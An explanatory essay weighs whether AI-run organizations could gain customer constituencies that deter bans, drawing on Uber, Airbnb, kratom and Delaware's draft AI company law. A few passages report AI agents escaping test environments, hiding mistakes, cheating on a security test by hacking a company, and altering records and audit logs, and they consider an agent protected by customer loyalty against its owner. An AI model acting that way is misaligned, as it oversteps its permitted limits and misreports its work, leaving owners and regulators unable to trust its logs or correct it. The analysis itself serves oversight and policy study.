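# Whether AI-run organizations could build human constituencies that defend them politically

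## What is an AI-run organization, and what does unbannable mean?

An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make the ordinary management decisions, regardless of who owns it. They decide what to stock, what to charge, which contracts to sign and perhaps whom to hire. Experimenters have begun to try this on a small scale, and officials in one American state have drafted a law for such companies.

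In the 2010s Uber, which sells rides through a phone app, and Airbnb, which connects travellers with people who rent out their homes, entered markets where the law was unclear or against them. When officials moved to restrict them, the companies asked their customers to object, and some officials backed down. An organization managed by an AI system, with few human employees, might try the same thing. It would need a constituency, meaning people whom officials must take into account because they will write, vote or protest over an issue. That constituency would have to be strong enough that officials who wanted a ban decided against one.

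No AI-run organization is known to have a mass following, so the evidence comes from related cases: platform companies, users who protested when a developer withdrew an AI model, experiments on persuasion, and governments that acted against popular services. Applying any of these cases to an AI-run organization requires inference, and some of the cases differ considerably from one.

### Regulatory entrepreneurship

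*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) uses its title term for running a business in which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan, as Uber and Airbnb did. Whether a company fits the definition depends on what it needs from the law. American carmakers have long lobbied against fuel-efficiency rules, but they don't fit because they weren't founded on a plan to make carmaking legal. Uber does fit, because most cities regulated taxis heavily, often through a small fixed supply of licences, and the legality of its core service was doubtful from the start.

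Barry and Pollman, both law professors, describe three tactics that go beyond ordinary lobbying. The companies start in a legal gray area, or simply break the rule, and keep trading while its legality is disputed. Meanwhile, they try to grow too big to ban by gathering customers faster than regulators can respond. If a regulator does act, they mobilize users to press officials on their behalf. The companies also hire lobbyists, but while corporations traditionally sought quiet access to officials, these companies want as many people as possible to notice the dispute.

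The standard example is from New York in 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a cap on Uber. The company added a button to its app that showed customers a twenty-five-minute wait under his plan and then sent them to a petition. The city dropped the cap, at least for a time. It is harder to establish how much the customers' messages contributed, and Uber has also lost fights like this one.

Money and a plan to change the law are not enough. ResponsibleOhio, a group that wanted to legalize marijuana in Ohio and reserve commercial growing for its backers, spent more than $20 million on a ballot initiative that failed. It was a regulatory entrepreneur with no existing customers to defend it. That may not be why it lost, since voters had reason enough to dislike the proposed monopoly.

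The law on AI management is also unclear. Nay argued in *Science* in 2023 that the laws of several states do not clearly prevent an AI agent, a system that acts on its own towards a goal, from operating a company. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) recall this argument in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Both have a stake in the subject. Nay runs Norm Ai, a firm that encodes law and regulation into AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. If they are right, a founder could put an AI agent in charge of a business now and argue about its legality later, much as Uber did.

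The parallel with Uber is limited because the legal doubt about Uber concerned the service it sold. An AI-run grocer would sell lawful groceries, and the doubt would concern only who managed the shop. Officials could therefore ban the AI manager and let the shop keep selling groceries, which would give customers much less to protest about. This is an inference, and it doesn't hold where the service depends on the AI system itself.

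### Degrees of AI management

Many managers already use AI, but that alone does not make an organization AI-run. At one end of the range, humans decide with AI help, as when a manager reads a model's sales forecast and then sets the price. If customers rally to an organization like that, its owners and managers benefit, as at Uber.

An organization becomes AI-run once humans approve AI decisions without really checking them. Suppose a manager signs two hundred purchase orders a day that an AI system has drawn up, and never refuses one. The system is then making the decisions, but outsiders would struggle to tell, because the paperwork looks the same as before and the company still has a human manager on file. A customer who writes to a legislator in the company's defence helps the owner, who keeps the profits, and the nominal manager, who keeps a job. The AI system's choices also continue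 to take effect. Whether that benefits the system depends on whether it has goals that continued operation would serve, which can't be determined from the arrangement alone.

Further along, the AI system openly manages the organization, and a human or a company only owns it. Public support then protects the owner's asset, and an owner who can retrain or replace the system captures nearly all of the gain. But if customers have grown attached to a particular agent, their loyalty protects that agent against its owner as well as against the state. An owner who replaced the agent the week after a successful campaign to defend it might face opposition from the same people.

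In the most extreme case, no human owner is in control. The owner might exist only on paper, or have lost the practical ability to intervene. Support for such an organization would preserve the AI system's control over money, contracts and data, and would benefit customers and suppliers incidentally. A campaign on its behalf would be hard to distinguish from one for an absentee owner, because the same kind of people would write to officials with the same request.

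### How far practice has come

In the trials so far, AI manages and people own. Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage alone. Its manager is an AI agent named Luna. According to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026), Luna decides on inventory, pricing and daily operations, posts a monthly update on the shop's blog, and hires employees. So an AI-run organization can have human staff, and Luna's could in principle speak up for the shop as other workers do for their employers. The shop's political influence is negligible. Customer dependence, meaning how much customers would lose if they had to replace a service or do without it, must be close to nil for one small store in a large city.

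The failures most relevant to AI management happened outside shops. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that AI companies have disclosed dozens of incidents in which their models escaped test environments, hid mistakes or interfered with United States government websites. In July 2026 a swarm of agents hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Fasken, also cites agents that ignored instructions and altered records and audit logs.

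None of these agents was running a business, but a manager has to follow its owner's instructions and keep honest books, and agents failed at both. The altered logs are the worse failure for public oversight, because a regulator who cannot watch an AI manager at work will depend on the manager's records.

### Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company

The most developed plan for AI-run organizations comes from Delaware, the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. In June 2026, a state committee that had studied business uses of AI proposed a new legal entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company or AIC, Spotlight Delaware reported. The proposal is written as a bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger,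 wrote the text, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*.

Under the draft, an AIC has exactly one member, roughly an owner, who supplies the capital in cash or liquid securities and designates an AI agent as manager. The agent runs the business and must document every action in a signed record. The member can change the agent's training and abilities and can dissolve the company at any time. If the agent stops serving as manager, the member has 30 days to name another and must run the business itself in the meantime. An AIC cannot be the member of another AIC, and an AIC with no member dissolves.

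The draft therefore rules out ownerless organizations on paper. But the member may be another Delaware company, and the draft has no rule about who or what controls that company, though it does require the member to name a human representative.

The main attraction of an AIC is limited liability. The AIC alone owes its debts, and a person it harms cannot hold the member liable merely by arguing that the company was the member's instrument or agent. That second protection applies only if the AIC had adequate capital when it acted. Its assets must exceed its liabilities, including contingent ones, by a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or near-cash. Regardless of capital, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's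 stated purpose.

But another clause requires the member to add whatever money is necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and creditors can enforce this duty. Read literally, the clause could oblige a member to put more money into a company after a large court judgment had used up its funds, which seems to conflict with a liability shield. A court would have to decide which provision prevails.

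The first AICs would operate inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a committee of officials and appointees can exempt participants from particular rules. The sandbox lasts 30 months, each test must finish within 24 months, and the Act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. If the sandbox opens six months after enactment, the latest date allowed, it closes just as the Act expires. The committee's final report can arrive up to six months after the last test ends, so legislators might have to vote on an extension before reading the report, while participants and their customers could lobby for the extension.

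Those customers could not be individuals, because a participant may test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and its definition of entity excludes individuals. This provision matters more for political support than any other, because it keeps an AIC from building a large base of individual customers while the sandbox lasts. An AIC could still have business customers, and a few hundred small firms that depended on it could get a state legislature's attention, though that too is an inference.

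Banking is the only business the draft excludes. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) describes the exclusion as covering financial services, but the draft's wording is narrower, and the drafting subcommittee has named financial technology, education and healthcare among the fields it would welcome.

Critics focus on liability. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea a solution in search of a problem. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia sees no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies might do. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects an "overly generous liability shield", as TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reported from the *Financial Times*. Fasken objects that fear of disgrace,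 dismissal or prison restrains human managers as much as damages do, and that an AI manager has none of these to fear. The draft would address part of the problem by presuming that an agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts. This would help plaintiffs prove their cases, but it would not replace the deterrent effect of prison.

Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define where liability lands, not to shield anyone from it. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told WHYY that the rogue agents some people cite broke out of technical sandboxes, while Delaware proposes a legal one. He added that nobody scraps the fire code when fire gets through a wall. His point is fair, but it leaves open Fasken's question of how inspectors can trust the logs when the agent under inspection may be able to alter them. The draft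 also exempts what participants submit to the state from public disclosure, so journalists and rival firms could not easily check those submissions either.

The dispute reached Congress when James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). Comer was concerned that AI companies and their investors could use the proposal to escape responsibility for "reckless harmful actions", and asked for all documents on the policy by 9 November. Meyer remarked on the timing, five days before an election, and said he would wait for the political winds to die down.

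Comer's leverage may be short-lived. Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), so he should lose the chair. But doubts about the plan cross party lines. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, told Delaware Public Media that the shield would encourage riskier models and that he saw the AIC as a way to raise more money from incorporations.

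Burns has a point about the money. Fees and taxes from incorporated companies bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and the Secretary of State has indicated that income from AICs is part of the reasoning behind them. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so it would take 20,000 of them to add one per cent to the $2 billion. But if AICs became popular, the state would have a financial reason to keep them, whatever customers thought.

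As of late November 2026, the subcommittee had finished its work, but the state's wider AI Commission still had questions and had not sent the draft bill to the governor or the legislature. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced it. The legislature returns in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

### Three meanings of unbannable

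People who call an AI-run organization impossible to ban may mean quite different things, and the Delaware draft helps to separate them.

People who call an AI-run organization unbannable may mean that it is technically impossible to stop, because the software would keep running, perhaps on computers abroad, after officials ordered it to close. Supporters of the AIC make a similar claim when they argue that AI-driven commerce is irresistible and will move offshore if American states refuse it. But that argument concerns AI commerce as a whole. If a particular company has customers, suppliers and a bank balance, officials can seize its money and cut off its trade. The draft gives them another means of stopping it, since every applicant must swear that it has the technical ability to terminate its agent. The oath helps only if the termination works, and the incidents of 2026 are a reason to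 ask for a demonstration.

They may instead mean that a constitution, a statute or a court forbids the ban. An AIC would have little legal protection of this sort. The Secretary of State could suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved at once, on reasonable grounds that include harm to the state's interests, and the only appeal would be to the sandbox committee. The General Assembly could amend or repeal the law at any time, and the change would bind every existing AIC. Under the draft, an AIC can sue in its own name, but only the member may bring an action to enforce its rights. An AI manager therefore could not go to court by itself to fight the AIC's closure, although the press has reported that the agent could file lawsuits.

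The remaining meaning is political, and it is the one in which customers' support could make an organization unbannable. From here on, "unbannable" means that officials want to ban an organization and have the legal power and technical means to do it, but hold back because of the political opposition they would face. Political protection can lead to legal protection. Regulatory entrepreneurs aim for this, and Airbnb achieved it in San Francisco, its home city, where its campaign changed the rules on short-term rentals.

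The political sense of "unbannable" is also easy to apply too early. A service that no official wants to close has not been tested, however many people use it. Defeating a milder measure also doesn't show that a company could survive a ban. Mayor de Blasio's proposed cap on Uber would have let the cars already on the road keep operating, and New York dropped it only temporarily.

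## How well does turning customers into lobbyists work?

Officials can treat a popular company gently even if it has never asked its customers for support. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, the political scientists Culpepper and Thelen (2020) call this platform power, meaning the political deference a company enjoys because many consumers rely on it for access to goods, services or information. They doubted that lobbying could explain the influence of companies like Amazon, Google and Uber. Amazon spent roughly $13 million on lobbying in the United States in 2017, about five times as much as five years earlier, but in their view it already had a political advantage before its lobbyists got involved. Politicians could expect millions of voters to notice any attempt to restrict Amazon, and few wanted that conflict.

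### Why officials defer

Lobbying depends on access to lawmakers. A company pays people to bring them information and arguments, usually out of public view, and controls what those people say. Nobody has to state the threat to move investment away, because officials already know that a manufacturer may build its next plant in another state and that voters will blame them for the lost jobs. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this a "punishing recoil."

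Platform power is automatic in the same way, but officials fear angering users whose daily routines they have disturbed, rather than losing jobs or investment. Google and Facebook employ few people for their size, and nobody expects a new rule to make them stop investing in their own services. If this is right, officials could still defer to an AI-run organization with hardly any jobs to take away, as long as it had the customers. This is an inference, since Culpepper and Thelen wrote about companies run by people.

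Depending on a company does not by itself make customers defend it politically. Households depend on their electricity company but have no affection for it, and because they can't go elsewhere, they want the state to control its prices. People are fond of Lego but could manage without it. Culpepper and Thelen argue that the big platforms combine dependence with gratitude, because customers feel that the company has freed them from something worse, such as expensive taxis or a trip to the shops. If people came to need an AI-run organization without liking it, officials would probably hesitate to cut it off, but customers might welcome strict regulation of it, as they do with the electricity company.

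The polls that Culpepper and Thelen cite, all from 2018, show goodwill toward technology companies. In one international survey, 74% of respondents trusted technology businesses to do what is right, and no other industry scored above 62%. In an American poll, 56% wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, while 39% wanted the government to do it. But a person who trusts a company may still not bother to write to a legislator on its behalf.

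### When customers stop being allies

Uber argued in Denmark, as it had successfully in America, that it gave customers an alternative to a stale taxi trade. Taxi companies replied that its low fares might depend on widespread tax evasion by drivers. The largest Danish union, 3F, then hired a comic actor to play "Poul Uberman" in short films, in which his colleagues and mother-in-law showed him what Uber was doing to the welfare state. The films drew more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber lost the argument. Culpepper and Thelen's explanation is that everyone is both a consumer and a citizen, and the unions got Danes to think as taxpaying citizens when they judged Uber.

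Deference also fails when customers discover that the company's interests conflict with their own. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through Google, Facebook and other platforms. The European Parliament was then drafting a privacy law, which companies had lobbied over with little public attention. Outrage at the revelations helped to make the law much stronger. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, California's legislature passed a sweeping privacy law within a week of its drafting. Neither law stopped anybody from using Google or Facebook, so customers could support both laws without giving up either service.

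Users must also be able to vote where the company is regulated. Uber's riders mostly live in the city that regulates it, while Airbnb's guests live elsewhere. In New York, a coalition of hotel unions, hotel owners, tenants and housing campaigners spent $3 million against Airbnb, which could rally its hosts but not its guests. Airbnb has since taken its case against European cities to the European Commission, where it can claim to speak for travellers from across the continent.

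Even voters in the right place have little influence over officials they don't elect. In 2015 Facebook spent $45 million promoting Free Basics, a free, stripped-down internet service it wanted to offer in India, and urged people to send supportive comments to the telecommunications regulator. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning its consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", and in February 2016 it ruled against the plan.

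The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, where Culpepper teaches, summarizes the research as showing that parliaments challenge platforms less often than independent regulators do. Culpepper and Thelen are more cautious in the article itself. They say that platform power is too recent to test systematically, and they predict that platforms will be weak before courts and competition authorities. If they are right, it matters who would have the power to close an AI-run organization. Under Delaware's draft, that would be the Secretary of State, whom the governor appoints, so the decision would be only one step removed from the voters.

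### Votes at stake

A rough formula shows why the number of users is a poor guide to a company's political strength:

V = N × (1 − r) × a

V is the number of votes an official could lose by imposing a ban. N is the number of users, r is the share of them who could easily replace the service, and a is the share of the rest who would change their vote because of the ban. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real company.

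Suppose a service has a million users in one city and a is 0.05, so that one in twenty of the people who would miss the service votes against a mayor who bans it. If 60% of users could easily replace it, 400,000 could not, and the mayor stands to lose 20,000 votes. If 90% could, the loss is 5,000. A mayor who won the last election by 15,000 votes has reason to fear the ban in the first case but little reason in the second. With these numbers, the ban becomes dangerous for the mayor when r, the share of users who could easily replace the service, falls below 0.7.

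The calculation subtracts one vote from the mayor's margin for each angry user, as if they all stayed home. A user who switches to the rival reduces the margin by two. If all the angry users switched, the totals would be 40,000 and 10,000, still above and below 15,000 respectively. Users who live elsewhere, can't vote or would never have supported the mayor don't reduce the margin, so the realistic value of a is very low for a service like Airbnb.

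Some voters want the ban, and their votes would offset the mayor's losses. Suppose the ban leads 10,000 people who would otherwise have stayed at home, such as taxi drivers and their families, to vote for the mayor. At r = 0.6, the mayor's net loss falls to 10,000 votes, which is within the margin. At r = 0.9, the mayor gains 5,000 votes by imposing the ban. The threshold for r drops from 0.7 to 0.5, so at least half the users would have to find the service hard to replace before the ban put the mayor's re-election at risk.

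Two of Uber's American campaigns, both described in Kang's *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), fit this reasoning fairly well. Miami-Dade County in Florida required customers to order any hired car other than a taxi an hour ahead and to pay a minimum fare far above taxi rates. Uber operated there anyway, with more than 10,000 drivers, and paid the fines. In January 2016 Jean Monestime, the chairman of the county commission and a former taxi driver, sponsored a bill that Uber said would force it out. Uber emailed its customers, urging them to write to their commissioners. Monestime's office got five to ten calls an hour, and within days he withdrew the proposal. The commission then backed a pro-Uber ordinance ten to two in a preliminary vote.

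Five to ten calls an hour is not many for a county of more than two million people. The commissioners may have been reacting to the support they imagined behind the calls, as Culpepper and Thelen would expect. They may also have listened to the mayor, the chamber of commerce and the University of Miami, all of whom endorsed Uber.

The outcome was the opposite in Austin, Texas, a few months later. Three-quarters of its residents commuted by car, so few of them relied on Uber or its rival Lyft. The city put its ridesharing rules to a public vote, the companies lost by 56% to 44%, and both left. Surveys found that most residents had little trouble without them, because smaller companies that accepted the city's rules took over the business. Customers learn how replaceable a service is only when it stops, so a company has more reason to threaten to leave than to do it. The Texas legislature later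 overrode Austin's rules, as Uber and Lyft had wanted.

Electric scooter companies copied Uber's methods and did worse. Bird and Lime spread to 125 cities within about a year. In Santa Monica they shut down their scooters to protest regulation and asked riders to rally at City Hall, but the city regulated them anyway. Kang points out that scooters cluttered the pavements and did not replace anything people hated. In the formula, r was high, and so was the number of voters who wanted action.

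An official's electoral margin also seems to matter. In *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition* (2019), Paik, Kang and Seamans studied bans on ridesharing in American cities from 2011 to 2015. Politicians who faced little competition and had spent longer in office were more likely to ban ridesharing. A safe seat lets a politician ignore angry riders, but long-serving politicians may also have had older ties to the taxi trade.

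### What happened across the American states

Individual campaigns leave it unclear whether the customers made the difference. In *By the People and for the People*, Wen, Walker and Yue (2024) looked for a pattern across the fifty states from 2012 to 2019. They studied user mobilization, their term for appeals like Uber's in Miami. They recorded a campaign in any state and year in which ridesharing companies asked users to sign an online petition to the state government, and dated legalization from the first state law allowing ridesharing.

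They also measured how strict each state's rules were by counting how many of four user protections it adopted: insurance above the level the companies had already accepted, fingerprint checks on drivers, a commercial licence, and a yearly third-party vehicle inspection. The taxi industry wanted all four and the ridesharing companies opposed them. The study measured lobbying as the companies' share of all the lobbyists registered in a state.

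Uber chose where to campaign, and if it mostly chose places where legislators were about to say yes, a simple comparison would credit its campaigns with victories that were coming anyway. Wen and colleagues tried to correct for this by using protests by Airbnb hosts as an instrument, a variable that predicts where campaigns took place but has no other influence on the result. Airbnb grew in the same years as Uber and met similar resistance in the same large cities, but it fought over different bills in different committees. The researchers first used the protests to estimate how likely a ridesharing campaign was in each state and year. They then included in their main equations the part of the campaign pattern that this estimate didn't explain, to control for Uber's hidden reasons for campaigning where it did.

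Petition campaigns were associated with a more than fourfold higher chance of legalization, and with user-protection rules more than 75% stricter than in similar states without a campaign. Lobbying was also associated with legalization, but with looser rules. When the companies' share of lobbyists rose by one standard deviation, legalization was almost 50% more likely and there were 20% fewer rules.

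Ridesharing was legal in 49 states by 2019, so the fourfold figure mostly describes how soon states legalized it rather than whether they did. The states also adopted few of the four protections. Wen and colleagues' totals add up to 39 rules across the 49 states, or about 0.8 each, so a 75% increase comes to less than one extra rule per state.

One of the four explanations tested for the stricter rules is that a flood of messages reminds legislators that voters are watching. Both effects were stronger where the two parties held nearly equal numbers of seats, which supports this explanation, though the link between close seat counts and stricter rules was only borderline.

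Another is that campaigns attract reporters, who also write about assaults and crashes. Where the press had published more stories about passenger safety in the previous year, campaigns did less to advance legalization and were associated with stricter rules. A company that mobilizes its customers may therefore also mobilize its opponents, which in the voting formula would raise both a and the number of people who want a ban.

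A company in a weak position might instead have accepted the stricter rules in return for legal status. To check, the researchers counted only rules that states passed after legalization, and campaigns were still associated with stricter rules. They treat this as evidence against such a bargain. The test looks fragile, because one of its control variables has an implausibly large coefficient and because it associates lobbying with stricter rules, contrary to the main result. A bargain could also include a promise of future rules, so rules passed after legalization could still be part of one.

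The last explanation is that users changed the company's message. They could edit the text before sending it in 54% of the campaigns, and only those campaigns were associated with stricter rules. Campaigns with editable messages and campaigns with fixed ones were both associated with legalization. Riders who asked their senators to keep Uber legal and to fingerprint its drivers would produce this pattern. But Wen and colleagues could not obtain the messages, and they call the evidence suggestive. The margins of error for editable and fixed messages also overlap.

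The study does not claim that these relationships are causal. Ridesharing and home-sharing were the two biggest industries of their kind, and a state that became friendlier to one may also have become friendlier to the other, in which case the Airbnb protests would not be a valid instrument. The existence of a petition was predictive, but the number of signatures was not. That may reflect poor data, since the signature counts came from archived web pages and newspaper reports.

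Wen and colleagues suspect that platforms get their power less from crowds of users than from expensive work behind the scenes. Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states in 2016. Its petition campaigns peaked in 2015 and then declined, while it kept hiring lobbyists. Wen and colleagues suggest Uber had learned the drawbacks of mobilizing users, but it may also have been running out of states to win over. The researchers' data can't settle the argument with Culpepper and Thelen, because if fear of Uber's riders kept a legislator from proposing a restriction, there would be no petition to count.

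If the customers of an AI-run organization behaved like Uber's riders, they would help it stay open and also ask for safeguards. That inference rests on one industry in one country. The safeguards could include a human manager, in which case the service would survive without AI management.

### Uber in New York, 2015 to 2018

New York first tried to limit Uber in the summer of 2015, with a bill to hold the large car-service companies to about 1% growth for a year while the city studied traffic. Uber fought the bill with the mock twenty-five-minute waits in its app, advertisements and celebrity supporters. It argued that the cap would hurt people outside central Manhattan, where yellow taxis seldom went. In July the city shelved the cap, and Uber agreed to share data for the study. The study, published in January 2016, attributed slower Manhattan traffic mainly to deliveries, construction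 and population growth.

Over the next three years, the people who wanted a limit became more numerous and more desperate. The number of for-hire vehicles in the city rose from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000. A taxi medallion, the transferable licence that every yellow cab needs, sold for more than $1 million in 2013 and, Kang reports, for less than $200,000 by 2016. Owners who had borrowed against their medallions owed more than the medallions were worth. Several taxi and car-service drivers killed themselves in the months before the city acted, one of them outside City Hall in February 2018. App drivers also had a grievance, because every new car left them with fewer fares.

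Uber again warned riders of long waits and asked them to object, but in August 2018 New York's City Council voted 39 to 6 to pause new for-hire vehicle licences for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and to have the city set minimum pay for app drivers. Mayor de Blasio signed the bills, and the city later extended the freeze.

Uber lost in 2018 even though it was a bigger part of New York life than in 2015. The formula suggests two reasons. More voters wanted the measure, and riders had little to lose from it at first, since every car already on the road could stay. In 2015 the app had shown riders a city with hardly any Ubers, but those who had believed it could see in 2018 that the cars were still coming.

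### California's Proposition 22

In California, the companies bypassed the legislature and appealed to voters. A state law that took effect in January 2020 treated workers as employees unless the hiring company could meet three conditions, and the state sued Uber and Lyft for ignoring it. In August a judge ordered them to comply. Both companies threatened to suspend service statewide, and an appeals court put the order on hold just before the deadline.

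By then the companies had Proposition 22 on the November ballot. It would keep app-based drivers as independent contractors and give them a few benefits, including guaranteed earnings for time spent on trips and, for those who worked enough hours, money towards health insurance. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates put about $200 million into the campaign. Their opponents, mostly unions, raised about $20 million.

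The companies also campaigned inside their apps. Before riders could order a car, Uber showed them a message warning of longer waits and higher prices if the measure failed. It also sent messages to drivers through the app they depended on for work. Some drivers sued, arguing that this was political coercion, but a judge declined to stop the messages before the election. TikTok later tried a similar appeal to its users when Congress moved against it.

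In an interview with Good Authority, a political science website, shortly before the vote, Thelen described such appeals as daring officials to alienate their own constituents. She said this works better in the United States than in other rich democracies because American regulation is split among many jurisdictions, investors will finance years of losses and legal battles, competition law favours companies that offer consumers low prices, and unions are weak. In countries with strong unions, many consumers are union members and are less willing to side with a company against workers.

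Proposition 22 passed with about 59% of the vote, and the state's supreme court upheld it in 2024. It is the clearest win an app company has had directly with the public, but it is weak evidence of customers' influence. The campaign outspent its opponents ten to one and might have won without customers' help. Some voters also thought they were helping drivers. The vote concerned the cost of labour, but the companies threatened to leave, which made it a question of whether the service would survive.

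A ballot campaign can win concessions even if it never reaches a vote. In 2011 Amazon spent millions on a California referendum to overturn a law that made it collect sales tax, then dropped the campaign when legislators agreed to delay the law by a year. An AI-run organization with enough money could buy the same kind of campaign. This is one more reason to assess a company's spending separately from its customers' loyalty when judging its political strength.

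### UberPop in the Netherlands

Uber's customers in the Netherlands did not save UberPop, a service that let people without a taxi licence carry passengers in their own cars. *Institutional entrepreneurship in the platform economy* (Pelzer, Frenken and Boon, 2019) reconstructs the episode from interviews and 322 newspaper articles. Uber launched UberPop in July 2014 without asking permission, then lobbied members of parliament to change the taxi law. Licensed drivers protested, and some attacked UberPop drivers in the street. The government's evaluation concluded that legalization was undesirable. Uber closed the service in November 2015 and continued with licensed drivers only.

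Pelzer and colleagues attribute the failure to the kind of approval UberPop had. People may accept a new service because they gain from it, because they think it right, or because they have stopped questioning it. UberPop's users accepted it because they gained from it, but Uber could not turn this into political support in a tightly regulated trade where others thought the competition unfair. Scholars of institutional change generally expect a campaigner to set out a persuasive vision before recruiting allies and lobbying. According to Sharing Cities Alliance's *Institutional Entrepreneurship in the Platform Economy*, which summarizes the research, Uber did all of these at once, and the taxi lobby exploited the incoherence.

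The explanation is plausible, but it comes from one country, and the six interviews that Pelzer and colleagues describe were all with officials or people in the taxi trade. A simpler explanation may be that Dutch riders who lost UberPop could still order a licensed driver in the same app, so they paid more but kept the service. This suggests that customers might not protest much if an official removed an AI manager but left the service nearly unchanged. That inference assumes customers don't value the AI manager itself.

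### Kratom users and the DEA

Kratom is a plant from Southeast Asia whose leaves act as a stimulant in small doses and somewhat like an opioid in larger ones. Some Americans take it for chronic pain or to get off stronger opioids. At the end of August 2016 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) announced that it would put kratom's two main active compounds in Schedule I, the most restrictive class of drugs, which includes heroin. The agency was using an emergency power that let it act without a public comment period, and the ban could have begun a month later.

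Kratom users had no app to prompt them and no company of Uber's size behind them. Within weeks, more than 100,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and users rallied nearby and called their representatives in Congress. About fifty House members signed a letter asking for a delay. In October the DEA withdrew its notice and invited comments, and it received more than 23,000.

Sellers had an interest in the outcome, and an advocacy group, the American Kratom Association, did much of the organizing. Still, many of the people who wrote in were defending something they believed they could not replace. In the formula's terms, r was close to zero and a was high, so a modest number of users had a large effect. The episode also shows that unelected regulators are not completely safe from this sort of pressure, since users who couldn't vote out the DEA could influence it through Congress.

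This comes closer than any of Uber's victories to an organization or product being unbannable in the political sense. The DEA had the legal power to ban kratom, announced a ban and then backed off. Political pressure may not have been the only reason, because scientists who wanted to study kratom also objected, and the agency said it wanted more evidence. The pressure also protected kratom only from the officials who felt it. Arkansas and Alabama had banned kratom earlier in 2016, and the DEA's retreat did not help users there.

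## What support is lost when an organization has few employees?

No large employer backed the kratom users, but most companies that face a damaging law can cite the jobs they provide. Legislators want jobs in their districts and listen when a company warns that it may cut them. Staff can vote, write letters and testify about what a closure would do to their families. Their union may lobby on the company's side. An AI-run organization with a dozen employees would have hardly any of this help, even if it had as many customers as Uber.

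### Why officials protect jobs

Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* summarizes the argument about the "punishing recoil" that Lindblom made in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private managers decide where to build, what to produce and whom to hire. A government can't order them to invest, so it offers inducements such as tax breaks, roads and helpful laws, whether or not they ask. When businesses get too few inducements, Lindblom wrote, "recession or stagnation is a consequence", and voters blame the government.

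Blokland's example is the Tesla factory in Brandenburg, a German state that many people had left since reunification. Tesla planned to spend about €5 billion on a car plant that would initially employ 12,000 people, and a similar amount on a battery plant that would employ 2,000. The project required new zoning, the clearing of 300 hectares of forest, a relocated railway station and a great deal of water in one of Germany's driest regions. Residents and environmental groups challenged it through the courts and the planning system. The state's economics minister, a Social Democrat, tweeted photographs of the site that he had taken from a plane. The plant opened in March 2022, eight months late, and the German chancellor attended the opening.

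Lindblom's argument covers prices and growth as well as jobs. Officials would still have a reason to be careful with an AI-run organization that supplied much of a region's food cheaply, though this is an inference. But layoffs do serious harm to particular people in a particular town, who know whom to blame, while higher prices take a little money from each of many people. If officials banned only the AI manager, the investment could stay, and they could present the ban as a way to create jobs.

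### What workers add when managers ask them to help

In *Politics at Work*, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studies "employer mobilization", his term for top managers trying to change their employees' political behaviour as a matter of policy. *When companies tell employees who to vote for* (Brancaccio and Rosas, 2024) notes that the practice is legal in the United States and that companies point out that unions do it too. In Hertel-Fernandez's 2015 survey, which covered 1,032 workers according to BenefitsPRO (2018), a quarter said their managers had ever contacted them about politics or made clear which candidates they preferred. Contact varies widely over time. In a separate national survey, about 5% of workers reported any in 2014–15, against 35% in the autumn of 2016, during a presidential campaign.

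Of the workers whom managers had contacted, 47% said the messages had changed something they did or believed about politics. Only 15%, or less than 4% of all workers, said they had become more likely to contact a legislator. These figures are self-reported, and people judge such influences poorly. One in five of those contacted had heard a warning that politics might lead to lost jobs, reduced hours or a closed workplace. Employers' requests worked best when they came with such warnings, according to the abstract of a journal article by Hertel-Fernandez, reprinted on Election Law Blog. An AI-run organization can warn customers that they may lose a service, but few customers would fear that as much as losing a job.

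In *Turning Americans into "Employee Voters"*, Hertel-Fernandez describes what companies gain from mobilizing their workers politically. Workers can help elect friendly candidates in close races and write to officials about a bill. They may also come to see politics from the company's point of view over the years. Politicians can meet constituents by visiting a factory, which is why the National Association of Manufacturers advises its members to arrange tours. Managers told him that mobilizing workers was about as effective as hiring lobbyists, but managers who run such programmes have reason to rate them highly.

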